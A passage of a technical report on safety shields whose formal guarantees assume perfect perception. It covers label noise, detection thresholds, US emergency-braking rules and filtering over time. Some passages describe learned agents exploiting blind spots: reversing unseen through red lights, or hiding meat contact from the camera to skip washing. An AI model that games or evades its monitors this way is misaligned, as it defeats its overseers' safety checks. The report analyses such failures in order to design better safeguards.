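With 30 per cent of labels corrupted, success fell to 61 per cent in CookieWorld but only to 97 per cent in SymbolWorld. Neither world had a shield or a safety rule. CookieWorld agents failed by running out of time, whereas SymbolWorld agents failed by collecting the wrong symbol. Nodari and Cerutti explain that one corrupted reading of the sign can put the machine into the state for another symbol, after which the agent will fail even if every later label is correct. Such failures were rare because the corruption had to occur at exactly the right moment.

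### How long an error lasts

One mislabelled image can leave an automaton in the wrong state even if the classifier labels the next image correctly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that when an agent tracks a single automaton state, an error in that state passes into all its later estimates.

In the kitchen, a later label can end the disagreement between the tracked and true states. From either clean or contaminated, {w} leads to clean and {m} leads to contaminated, so one correctly reported wash or contact with meat makes the two states agree again. The label ∅ changes neither state, and since it is the label at most steps, an error can last a long time.

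Suppose the detector for m has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per step, and its errors are independent. If a clean robot goes 100 steps without touching meat or washing, the probability of at least one spurious contamination is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If the robot washes every 100 steps and the detector for w reports each wash correctly, the tracked state will be wrong on about 37 per cent of the steps in between, even though the detector is wrong on only 1 per cent of them.

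A 1 per cent false-alarm rate for w has a more serious effect. If the robot has touched meat and does not wash for 50 steps, the probability that a false report of washing erases the contamination is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

The shield will then permit the salad until the robot really washes or the detector reports another contact with meat.

A false s in the contaminated state has the longest-lasting effect, because no label leads out of violation. If the robot spends 200 steps of a shift contaminated, a 1 per cent per-step false-alarm rate for s gives an 87 per cent chance that the automaton will enter violation even if the robot never touches salad. The shield then blocks everything until a person checks the salad and restarts the automaton.

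Labelling errors can make a correct automaton perform worse than an approximate one. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on fetching coffee and taking it to an office while avoiding a forbidden location, with noise in the sensors for all three. Agents with a correct hand-written reward machine did worse than agents that had learned a machine from the noisy labels. With the correct machine, every step carried a small probability of a false move into the final state. This probability accumulated and could end the episode early. It accumulated more slowly with the learned machine. The final state here meant success rather than violation, and the agents tracked probabilities over states instead of a single state. But a violation state also has no exit, so false entries into it would accumulate in the same way.

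Real errors are rarely independent. A detector that mistakes beetroot for meat may report m at every contact with beetroot and at no other time. If the false-alarm rate averages 1 per cent, the probability of a spurious contamination during a 100-step shift could be anywhere from 1 per cent, if all the errors fall in one shift out of a hundred, to 100 per cent, if each shift has exactly one. The figure of 63 per cent assumes independent errors and is therefore only an illustration.

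The agent's behaviour also affects how often labelling errors occur. In one environment from Li and colleagues (2024), an agent drives through a junction to collect a package and returns home, where it receives a penalty if it ran a red light on the way. Its only camera faces forwards, so the agent cannot see the light when it crosses in reverse. Agents that treated each predicted label as correct often reversed through red lights because it was faster. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, an earlier paper by the same group (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), explains that if the light is green more often than red, the most likely label for an unseen light is "not red", so the tracked state never records the offence.

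A robot that learns behind a shield could develop a similar habit. Suppose the shield makes it wash after every visible contact with meat. Washing takes time, so the robot would finish the task sooner if it handled the meat where its arm blocks the camera. If it learned to do this, a missed-detection rate measured before training would be too low, even if the detector had not changed.

### The premise that fails

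The shield's safety proof works by induction. Let xₜ be the robot's position at time t and qₜ the true automaton state. The starting pair (x₀, q₀) is in the winning region W. If (xₜ, qₜ) is in W and the robot takes an action from permitted(xₜ, qₜ), then (xₜ₊₁, qₜ₊₁) is also in W, by the definition of "permitted". No pair in W contains the violation state, so the robot never breaks the rule.

With a fallible detector, however, the robot takes an action from permitted(xₜ, q̂ₜ). The induction still works if

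permitted(xₜ, q̂ₜ) ⊆ permitted(xₜ, qₜ),

that is, if the tracked state permits nothing that the true state forbids. The proof secures this by assuming that every label is correct, which makes q̂ₜ equal to qₜ. A missed m or a false w breaks the inclusion. A false m preserves it, since the robot merely has fewer actions to choose from, but it may break the separate promise that the shield always permits at least one action.

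The proof also assumes that the labels used to calculate W are correct. If the map omits the salad, W is wrong, and the robot can break the rule even when the tracked state is right.

If the automaton is correct, δ expresses the rule, and if the synthesis algorithm is correct, W follows from δ and the labelled model. Neither kind of correctness shows whether the gripper touched meat a minute ago. If the detector missed that contact, the shield will still look up the actions permitted in the state clean, even if engineers recheck δ or recompute W with a better algorithm.

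This assumption is common to controllers with formal guarantees. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, observe that such guarantees rely heavily on perfect perception. Scarbro and colleagues define perfect perception as ρ(o) = s for every state s and every observation o that s can produce, where ρ(o) is the state that the perception system estimates from o. A single misleading image of one state breaks this condition, so even a detector that is right 99.9 per cent of the time fails it.

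Scarbro and colleagues prove a safety bound under this condition. Their shield permits an action only if some later course of action could keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed look-ahead to at most λ. If the robot starts safely and never gets stuck, it reaches an unsafe state within n steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is about 9.5 per cent. This bound accounts for chance in the environment but not for mistakes in perception, so the true risk with a fallible detector may be higher.

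A wrong label could even disable the shield described by Alshiekh and colleagues, because that shield stops blocking actions once the environment departs from the shield's model of it. If a faulty sensor showed the water tank in their example jumping from 50 to 90 litres in one second, far faster than the model allows, the shield would no longer block valve commands.

### When a proposition's meaning does not fit

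A detector can do what its designers asked and still supply the wrong label. For example, if the new kitchen serves plant-based burgers, it may be unclear whether an uncooked plant-based patty counts as "raw meat".

Measuring a detector's accuracy does not settle that question. A test set of 1,000 images might include 50 of the gripper touching raw beef, 50 of it touching an uncooked plant-based patty, and 900 of it touching neither. A detector that reports m for both beef and patties scores 100 per cent if the annotators counted patties as raw meat and 95 per cent if they did not. A detector that reports m only for beef scores 95 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second. Accuracy measures agreement with the annotators' instructions, which may be wrong for this kitchen.

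The right labelling instructions depend on the purpose of the rule, which the automaton does not record. The rule may exist to prevent food poisoning or to keep the salad vegetarian. In a kitchen where the only meat is raw, both purposes give the same labels in every demonstration. If the new kitchen also has cooked bacon, the labels differ, because touching salad after cooked bacon may be hygienic but does not keep the salad vegetarian. The patty is easy to label if the purpose is to keep the salad vegetarian, but if the purpose is hygiene, the labeller must know what bacteria an uncooked patty may carry.

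The test for dangerous errors also applies to mistaken definitions. Defining m too narrowly is dangerous, and so is defining w too broadly, for instance by counting a quick rinse as washing. Defining m too broadly causes over-blocking. The usual remedies for detector errors do not help, because more training images would make the detector apply the mistaken definition more reliably, and a second camera would lead to the same wrong label.

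Research on noisy labels mostly omits the case where designers choose the wrong labelling function. Li and colleagues (2022) note that reward machines have worked well when labelling functions "faithfully reflect the intended interpretation" of their symbols. Their mathematical framework then assumes that one true labelling function exists but is hidden from the agent, and it treats errors as departures from that function. A detector that perfectly reproduces a wrongly chosen function therefore has no errors in this framework.

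### Equal accuracy, opposite effects

Even when everyone agrees on what m means, a detector's overall accuracy is a poor guide to safety. Suppose the gripper touches raw meat on 100 of 10,000 steps. Detector A never reports m, so it misses all 100 contacts. Detector B reports all 100 but also raises 100 false alarms. Both are right on 9,900 steps, which makes them 99 per cent accurate. With A, the shield never stops the robot from touching the salad, even when the gripper is contaminated. With B, and with correct labels for s and w, the robot never touches salad with a contaminated gripper, but it may have to wash up to 100 times unnecessarily.

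Half of B's reports of meat are false, even though it errs on only about 1 per cent of the steps without meat. This problem is common when a proposition is rarely true. Parac, Nodari and colleagues give the example of a grid with coffee in two of its 108 cells and a sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time whether or not coffee is present. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that coffee is there is only 65 per cent.

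Reporting the rates of missed detections and false alarms separately would distinguish A from B, but these rates don't show how many errors are dangerous. Suppose that in a shift of 1,000 steps the robot is contaminated ten times, for 20 steps each time, and the detector for w raises ten false alarms. If the false alarms are spread evenly, about two will fall in the contaminated periods. If the detector mistakes the sheen of chicken juice on the gripper for water, all ten may fall in those periods. The accuracy and the false-alarm rate are the same in both cases, but the second has about five times as many dangerous errors.

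Badithela and colleagues consider a simpler version of this problem, in which a self-driving car must stop before a stretch of pavement if a pedestrian is there and must not stop otherwise. Its classifier chooses between "pedestrian", "other object" and "empty", so there are six ways to confuse one class with another. Confusing an object with an empty pavement, or the reverse, has no effect if the car treats them alike. Mistaking a pedestrian for either of the other classes makes the car fail to stop, and mistaking either of them for a pedestrian makes it stop needlessly. Overall accuracy counts all six errors equally. Badithela and colleagues add that tuning for high recall, as engineers typically do with safety-critical detectors, is not always the best way to satisfy the formal requirements, which in this example also forbid needless stops.

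Some researchers have proposed measures that give more weight to more dangerous errors. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) gives the example of a detector that finds two of the four objects in a road scene. Its recall is 0.5 whichever two it misses, although missing a nearby car is far more dangerous than missing a distant one. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) scores a perception system on whether it detects potentially dangerous objects in time. In one of its tests, recall was 0.35 and the safety score was 0.58, while in another both were 0.13.

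Such measures weigh an error by the danger in the current scene. With a safety automaton, the importance of an error also depends on what happened earlier. For example, missing a contact with meat matters only if the gripper was clean beforehand. Running the automaton twice on the same recordings, once with true labels and once with reported ones, would give a more informative measure, which is the number of steps at which the state reached from the reported labels permits an action that the state reached from the true labels forbids.

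## How should missed detections be traded against false alarms?

A neural network that detects m usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the designers choose a *threshold* above which the score counts as a report of raw meat. Lowering the threshold makes the detector miss fewer contacts but raise more false alarms. Plotting one error rate against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and choosing a threshold means choosing a point on it. To reduce both errors at once, the designers need a better detector, perhaps one with a second camera.

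### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an action would cause harm, C_harm the cost of that harm, and C_block the cost of blocking a safe action. Permitting the action costs p · C_harm on average. Blocking it costs (1 − p) · C_block, because the block is needless only if the action was safe. The shield should therefore block when

p · C_harm > (1 − p) · C_block, which is the same as p > C_block / (C_block + C_harm).

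If harm is 100 times as bad as a needless block, the shield should block whenever p exceeds 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The threshold depends only on that ratio, but someone still has to decide how many wasted washes are as bad as one contaminated salad. The rule also assumes that blocking always prevents the harm.

Most of the borderline actions that a shield blocks under this rule would have been safe. If each blocked action had a 1 per cent chance of causing harm, about 99 in every 100 would have caused none.

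### Rare hazards

Suppose 0.1 per cent of the robot's proposed actions would cause harm, and the detector catches 95 per cent of these but raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful and the shield blocks 95 of them. It also blocks 1,998 of the 99,900 safe actions, so about 95 per cent of its blocks are needless. For half the blocks to be justified, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent.

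This shield may still be worth having. If one harm is as bad as 100 needless blocks, preventing 95 harms is worth 9,500 needless blocks, far more than the 1,998 it causes. But another threshold might do better. The table compares four points on an invented curve for this detector, again over 100,000 actions, with losses measured in needless blocks.

| Harmful actions caught | False-alarm rate | Harms permitted | Needless blocks | Total cost if a harm costs 100 | Total cost if a harm costs 1,000 |
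|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 30 | 100 | 3,100 | 30,100 |
| 85% | 0.5% | 15 | 500 | 2,000 | 15,500 |
| 95% | 2% | 5 | 1,998 | 2,498 | 6,998 |
| 99% | 10% | 1 | 9,990 | 10,090 | 10,990 |

If a harm is 100 times as bad as a needless block, the best of these settings catches 85 per cent of harmful actions. Moving to 95 per cent prevents ten more harms but adds about 1,500 needless blocks, or 150 for each harm prevented. Each additional action blocked has only a 0.7 per cent chance of causing harm, below the 1 per cent threshold at which blocking becomes worthwhile. If a harm is 1,000 times as bad as a needless block, catching 95 per cent is the best choice.

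The best setting also depends on how common the hazard is. In a new kitchen where harmful actions are ten times rarer, the 95 per cent setting would prevent 9.5 harms, equivalent to 950 needless blocks, but would cause about 2,000 needless blocks, so the robot would do better with no shield. The 70 per cent setting would still be worthwhile, since it would prevent harms equivalent to 700 needless blocks and cause only 100. A threshold chosen in the first kitchen can therefore be wrong in the second even if the detector's error rates stay the same.

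### Calibrated probabilities

The cost rule works only if p is a real frequency. A detector's scores are *calibrated* if the proposition is true in 1 per cent of the cases that score 0.01, and likewise for every other score. A network's raw scores are often not calibrated. If a detector gives a score of 0.002 to actions that cause harm 2 per cent of the time, a shield with a threshold of 1 per cent will permit them all, and the average cost will be twice that of blocking them.

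Calibration can also fail when a detector is moved to a new environment. Suppose the designers calibrated the detector for m in a sandwich kitchen, where the gripper touches raw meat on 1 per cent of steps, and then installed it at a butcher's counter, where it does so on 10 per cent. Even if contacts look the same in both places, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of m by 11. A score of 0.005 now corresponds to a probability of about 5 per cent, but a shield with a 1 per cent threshold would not act because the score is still below that threshold. The designers can correct for this if they know how often m occurs in the new kitchen.

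Checking calibration near such a low threshold takes a lot of data. If a detector is perfectly calibrated, about 10 of 1,000 labelled steps with a score of 0.01 should be true cases, but chance could easily produce as few as 4 or as many as 17.

### A threshold for each proposition

The dangerous errors in the kitchen are missing m and falsely detecting w, so the two detectors need very different thresholds. Suppose either error leads to harm 100 times as bad as a needless wash. The detector for m should then report meat when its probability exceeds 1 per cent, and the detector for w should report a wash only when its probability exceeds 99 per cent.

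Not every missed contact leads to harm, however. If only one missed contact in ten is followed by the robot touching salad before its next wash, the average loss from a missed contact is 10. The threshold for m then rises to 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

The threshold for proposition s should be low in the map, where missing salad permits harm, and higher in the touch sensor, where a false report can halt the robot. For the robot with the hot pan and the knife, the threshold for "a person is near" should change with the automaton state. With the same cost ratio, it should be about 1 per cent while the robot holds the pan and about 99 per cent while it holds the knife.

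### What needless blocks cost

C_block is easy to underestimate. If each of the 1,998 needless blocks in the earlier example led to a 30-second wash, the washing would take almost 17 hours. A false alarm can also leave the robot stuck, and C_block then includes the time a person takes to free it.

Operators may switch the shield off if it raises frequent false alarms. In the example, the setting that catches 95 per cent of harmful actions produces about four times as many needless blocks as the one that catches 85 per cent. If operators switched the shield off more than about 11 per cent of the time at the 95 per cent setting but never at the 85 per cent setting, the 95 per cent setting would prevent fewer harms. This assumes that hazards are equally common whether the shield is on or off.

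An intervention can also create a hazard. A robot that stops because it falsely detects a person may be left holding a pan of hot oil. Suppose the delay from a needless block counts as a loss of 1, and the block has a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident with a loss of 100. Then C_block is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6, and the threshold for blocking an action whose harm would be 100 rises from about 1 per cent to 5.7 per cent.

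### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) on public roads also has to trade missed detections against false alarms. A car uses sensors to detect vehicles and pedestrians ahead, and its software applies the brakes if a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked enough. Like a shield, AEB overrides another decision-maker based on perception that can be wrong, although it does not track a safety automaton.

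In May 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The rule created FMVSS No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on all new light vehicles. NHTSA expects the standard to save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. It also cites estimates by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that existing systems reduce front-to-rear crashes by 50 per cent and pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 per cent. Those estimates date from 2020 and 2022, so they describe systems whose thresholds carmakers chose before the rule existed.

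The table summarises the track tests in the regulation *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, as published online in the eCFR.

| What is ahead | Car's speed (km/h) | Light | To pass, the car must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 10–80, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | Day | Avoid contact |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | Day | Avoid contact |
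| Car braking from the same speed, 12–40 m ahead | 50 or 80 | Day | Avoid contact |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 | Day and dark | Avoid contact |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 | Day | Avoid contact |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars | 10–50 | Day | Avoid contact |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 | Day and dark | Avoid contact |
| Adult walking along the car's path | 10–65 | Day and dark | Avoid contact |
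| Steel plate lying on the road | 80 | Day | Add less than 0.25 g of braking |
| Gap of 4.5 m between two parked cars | 80 | Day | Add less than 0.25 g of braking |

The last two are the false-activation tests. The limit of 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, applies to braking beyond the driver's own. These tests show whether a car brakes wrongly in two known situations, but not how often it does so in ordinary driving.

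The light-vehicle tests also exclude some reported triggers of false braking. Truck drivers have described false braking set off by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a curve, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a trucking magazine. The tests take place on a straight path with nothing overhead and, apart from the test objects, nothing within 7.4 metres on either side, so a car that brakes falsely in either situation could still pass.

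### The dispute over false braking

Carmakers and suppliers including Honda, Nissan, Volkswagen and Bosch argued that the standard would cause more mistaken braking, as Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) reported. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, submitted simulations in which a car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction. It argued that a driver behind could not react that fast and would probably hit the braking car. Toyota added that higher test speeds force a system to brake earlier, before it is clear what the driver in front intends. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may change direction and avoid the collision themselves.

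In November 2024 NHTSA rejected these objections in a response with the same title as the original rule. It called them largely speculative because the carmakers had supplied no data showing that false braking would become more common. It also believed that well-designed systems would not brake falsely, especially if they had redundant sensors or kept updating their information as the car approached. The carmakers expected to meet the tests by moving along the curve towards more false alarms, while NHTSA expected better technology to reduce both kinds of error.

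NHTSA had no estimate of how often false braking occurs, so its economic analysis assumed that the rate would stay the same. It estimated that the rule's benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs, so extra false braking would have to cancel at least 94 per cent of the benefits before the rule cost more than it saved. This is a strong argument for having the rule, but it does not show that "no contact" is the best requirement. Similarly, a shield can be better than no shield even if its threshold is in the wrong place.

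Toyota and Volkswagen proposed a laxer requirement that would allow contact at up to about 10 km/h. NHTSA calculated that low-speed contact with pedestrians would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death each year, a loss it valued at $179.1 million. Choosing between the two requirements also depends on how much false braking the laxer one would prevent. NHTSA's analysis left that out because it assumed a constant rate of false braking.

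NHTSA acknowledged that its two false-activation tests were not comprehensive and said it would deal with other cases through defect investigations and recalls. One investigation, opened in May 2023, concerns Freightliner trucks. Land Line reports that it began with 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle present, that some trucks stopped completely in the travel lane, and that the investigation is still active. The complaints show that the hazard is real, but calculating a false-alarm rate would also require the number of trucks and the distance they drove. Drivers may also leave many false activations unreported.

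The rule's future is uncertain. The Alliance challenged it in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal is still open to public comment, although NHTSA's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes it sound final.

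NHTSA explained that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speeds or in low light. These results weaken NHTSA's 2024 argument that better technology would make the trade-off unnecessary, but they do not show that false braking has increased. NHTSA is now asking for data on whether it has. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement from the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety that calls the extension "an unnecessary delay".

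### Blocking when in doubt

The case for blocking whenever in doubt is strongest when the possible harm is severe and an unnecessary block causes little disruption. Even a slow collision can seriously injure a pedestrian. NHTSA estimates that an impact at 0 to 5 miles per hour carries a 75 per cent chance of a minor injury and a 1 per cent chance of a serious injury or worse. In the kitchen, an unnecessary wash is a minor inconvenience compared with food poisoning. But the shield still needs a threshold for how likely harm must be before it blocks an action. A learned detector almost never rules harm out completely, so a shield that blocked every action with any chance of causing harm would stop the robot altogether.

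The opposing argument is that a shield should accept some risk so that people keep using it. The Alliance's president predicted that FMVSS No. 127 would "endlessly" frustrate drivers, but he was speaking for companies that wanted the rule changed. Better evidence would come from comparing how often people switch off otherwise identical systems set to different thresholds.

The US rule addresses this problem by largely prohibiting the off switch. Carmakers may provide one only in police vehicles, though a system may also turn itself off in certain modes, such as towing. NHTSA refused the carmakers' request for a manual control. The restriction keeps the protection in place but does not address the crashes that false braking may cause. A kitchen owner can usually disable a shield or go back to a robot without one, so the risk of disuse is a stronger reason to limit false alarms in a kitchen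 than in a car.

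## What does filtering detections over time gain, and what does it cost?

Moving a detector's threshold trades missed detections for false alarms, or the reverse. Combining detections from several video frames can reduce both, because correct detections in the surrounding frames may outweigh a mistake in one. A *filter* between the detector and the automaton does this, changing a label only when the detector's recent outputs support the change.

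### Voting

The simplest filter reports a proposition when the detector has reported it in at least k of the last n frames. Suppose the detector for m reports meat in 90 per cent of the frames in which the gripper touches it, and in 5 per cent of the other frames. If errors in different frames are independent, a 3-of-5 vote detects a contact that lasts five frames with probability

10(0.9)³(0.1)² + 5(0.9)⁴(0.1) + (0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.991.

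Replacing 0.9 with 0.05 and 0.1 with 0.95 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.12 per cent. The vote cuts missed detections by a factor of about 12 and false alarms by a factor of about 43. The table gives the results for other values of k.

| Frames required out of five | Contacts detected | False alarms | Shortest contact that can pass without help from a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 22.6% | 1 frame |
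| 2 | over 99.9% | 2.3% | 2 frames |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.12% | 3 frames |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.003% | 4 frames |
| 5 | 59.0% | below 0.001% | 5 frames |

### Two thresholds and a Markov filter

Voting discards the detector's scores. A filter with two thresholds uses them. It might switch the proposition on when the score rises above 0.8 and off only when the score falls below 0.4. If the scores are 0.85, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.60, a single threshold at 0.72 switches the proposition on, off, on and off, while the two-threshold filter keeps it on. The two-threshold filter prevents flicker and adds no delay once the score passes the upper threshold, but one false spike above 0.8 keeps the proposition on until the score drops below 0.4.

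A *hidden Markov filter* keeps a probability b that the proposition is true. Let a be the probability that a false proposition becomes true between two frames, and r the probability that a true one becomes false. Before the next frame arrives, the filter updates b to

b′ = b(1 − r) + (1 − b)a.

If the detector has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the new probability after a positive report is

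b′d / (b′d + (1 − b′)f),

and after a negative one it is

b′(1 − d) / (b′(1 − d) + (1 − b′)(1 − f)).

If the proposition is "a person is near", with a = r = 0.01, d = 0.9, f = 0.05 and a starting probability of 1 per cent, three positive reports in a row raise the probability to 27, then 87, then 99 per cent. Three negative reports after that lower it to 85, then 36, then 6 per cent. The same kind of update can run over the states of a whole automaton instead of a single proposition.

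### Frames that err together

All these gains depend on independent errors. If all five frames are always right or wrong together, the vote is no more accurate than a single frame, detecting 90 per cent of contacts and raising false alarms 5 per cent of the time. With modest correlation, where the five frames share one outcome a fifth of the time and are otherwise independent, the false-alarm rate is 1.1 per cent, more than nine times the rate for independent errors.

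Consecutive frames tend to err together because they show nearly the same scene. If the robot's arm hides the chicken in one frame, it probably hides it in the next, and a beetroot that looks like meat will keep looking like meat until someone removes it. *PEM* (2023), a work on simulating the perception errors of self-driving cars, lists several causes that can last for many frames, including distance, occlusion and dark or metallic surfaces. *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (2025), however, recommends a majority vote over 50 frames, on the grounds that blur, occlusion and poor lighting often spoil only isolated frames. That is plausible for blur, but poor lighting usually lasts until someone changes the lighting.

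*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) models misses as a two-state Markov chain, set by the share of time an object is missed and the average length of a miss. If a detector misses 10 per cent of frames, in runs that average ten frames, a 3-of-5 vote still misses about 9.8 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent if the misses were independent. Piazzoni and colleagues argue that one long gap in detection may matter more than the average error, and a score averaged over frames does not distinguish long gaps from scattered misses.

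The hidden Markov filter has the same weakness. With the rates above, every positive report multiplies the odds by 18, even if the new frame is almost a copy of the last. If the detector mistook the same beetroot for meat in three frames, the filter's probability of meat would rise to 99 per cent. One remedy is to add a hidden state for a lasting fault, such as the arm blocking the camera. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to a car's cruise control, modelling missed detections as a Markov chain.

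Annotators need to label continuous stretches of video to measure the correlation, because scattered frames contain no information about it. The designers can then compute c, the probability of a false alarm given that the previous frame had one. With a false-alarm rate of f, the correlation between false alarms in neighbouring frames is (c − f)/(1 − f). If f is 5 per cent and c is 81 per cent, the correlation is 0.8. Repeating the calculation for frames further apart shows how far apart they must be for their errors to be roughly independent. If that gap is two seconds, 50 consecutive frames at 25 frames per second provide little more evidence than a single frame.

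Running the filter on the labelled video and counting its errors is even more direct, but the result holds only for the conditions in the recordings. *The missing link* (2021), which describes how to argue that a driving system's perception is safe, requires a "linking expression" that uses single-frame error rates to bound the rate of dangerous error sequences. The expression can differ between conditions because rain, for instance, may make errors cluster.

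### Touches and lasting conditions

A brief event may end before a vote can confirm it. If the gripper brushes raw chicken for two frames, a 3-of-5 vote needs a false alarm in a nearby frame to reach three reports. With the rates above and independent errors, the vote registers such a touch only about 22 per cent of the time, while the raw detector reports it in at least one frame 99 per cent of the time.

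Longer contacts pass the vote but reach the automaton late. At ten frames per second, a 3-of-5 vote can confirm a contact no sooner than 0.2 seconds after the first frame that shows it. This delay is harmless if the robot needs a second to move the gripper from the tray to the salad. But if a scrap of chicken lies on the rim of the salad bowl, the gripper may touch the chicken and then the salad before the automaton enters the contaminated state.

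Touches and lasting conditions therefore need different filters. The automaton keeps a record of a touch once it is reported, so the filter needs only one reliable report. A faster camera, or a second sensor read at the same moment, such as a force sensor, can provide better evidence for that report. When a person stays near the robot for ten seconds, the filter has about 100 frames to use. Fire also lasts, and *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) passes fire and smoke detections to an alarm only after they persist over several frames. It reports a sharp fall in false alarms with negligible loss of sensitivity. The same rule would discard many touches.

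Leaving touches unfiltered can also cause miscounts. Repeated reports of m don't affect the kitchen rule, but a rule that permits only two touches would count them as three if the detector flickered during one. Ignoring further reports for a short period after the first would prevent this without delaying the first.

### Entering quickly and leaving slowly

Filters can also require more evidence for one proposition than for another. In the kitchen, the dangerous errors are missing m and falsely detecting w. The filter for m should therefore accept a single report, so that the automaton moves to the contaminated state at once, while the filter for w should wait for several, so that the automaton stays in that state until the evidence of washing is strong.

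If the detector for w (a wash) has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per step and its errors are independent, the risk that a false wash erases the automaton's record of contamination within 50 steps is 39 per cent. Requiring two consecutive reports lowers that risk to about 0.5 per cent. If errors occur at the same rate but in runs averaging ten steps, the risk is about 5.8 per cent without the filter and 5.1 per cent with it, so the filter helps little. A real wash lasts many seconds, so designers can use a much longer test than two reports.

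A low threshold makes the Markov filter quicker to switch a proposition on than off. If missing a person is ten times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is about 9 per cent. In the example above, it then takes one positive report to switch "a person is near" on and three negative reports to switch it off.

The drawback is over-blocking. A false report of m takes effect at once, and the robot must then complete a wash long enough for the filter to register it. Some propositions are restrictive in one automaton state and permissive in another, as "a person is near" is for the robot with the hot pan and the knife. For these, the filter must accept the proposition at once in the first state but wait for sustained evidence in the second.

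### What experiments have measured

The published measurements come from driving, surgery and camera faults rather than safety automata, but they show the same trade-off.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests a monitor that flags a driving model when its stated reasoning does not match its planned path. The test used 92 planning steps, 25 of which people had judged inconsistent. Accepting every flag caught 22 of those 25 and raised 16 false alarms (precision 0.58, recall 0.88). Requiring two consecutive flags caught 15 and reduced the false alarms to 2. Requiring three caught only 11, with no further reduction in false alarms. The sample is small, and the study did not test whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer.

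The main drawback of filtering in surgical video was delay. *A Closed-Form Temporal Readout for Surgical Triplet Recognition* (2026) adds a filter called STRIDE to seven programs that recognise which instrument is doing what to which tissue. With recall held at 0.5, false alarms fell from 0.98 to 0.58 per second on average, while the mean delay in recognising the start of an action grew from 6.4 to 9.3 seconds. A surgeon reviewing a recording could accept that delay, but it would be too long for a shield for a moving robot.

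*Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention* (Roy, Aggarwal and Yin, 2026) used hidden Markov filters to detect blurred, dark or blocked cameras. The filters raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faulty and fault-free frames, by 3 to 8 percentage points over a threshold applied to each frame separately. However, they detected artificially inserted faults 3 to 6 frames late. In rain, they misclassified the quick flicker of droplets as a lasting fault, which made the system switch settings more often. Roy and colleagues conclude that the filter's timescale should match that of the fault.

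More frames help little if they contain the same information. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a monitor to predict, from a neural network's internal activity, whether the network had missed an object in a laser scan of the road. They compared a version that used one scan with an otherwise identical version that used four, spanning 1.5 seconds. The probability that the monitor ranked a scan with a miss above one without rose from 0.686 to 0.704. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of misses, the four-scan version raised false alarms on 76 per cent of scans without a miss, down from 82 per cent. That rate is too high for the monitor to be a shield's only input, and Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using it only alongside other evidence.

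### Shields that allow for delay

If a filter delays labels by a known amount, the designers can include that delay in the model from which they compute the shield. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for this. Suppose observations arrive up to δ steps late. At step t, the shield has received the state at step t − δ and the δ actions the agent has chosen since. These determine the set of states the environment could now be in. The shield permits an action only if safety remains guaranteed from every state in that set, given that later observations will also arrive late.

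In the kitchen, suppose the label m arrives one step late and scraps of meat may lie anywhere on the bench. After a step on the bench, the shield cannot determine whether the robot is contaminated until the label for that step arrives, so it blocks the salad until then. The robot loses one step if it can wait somewhere without touching anything. If it can touch something at every step, the shield may never permit the salad.

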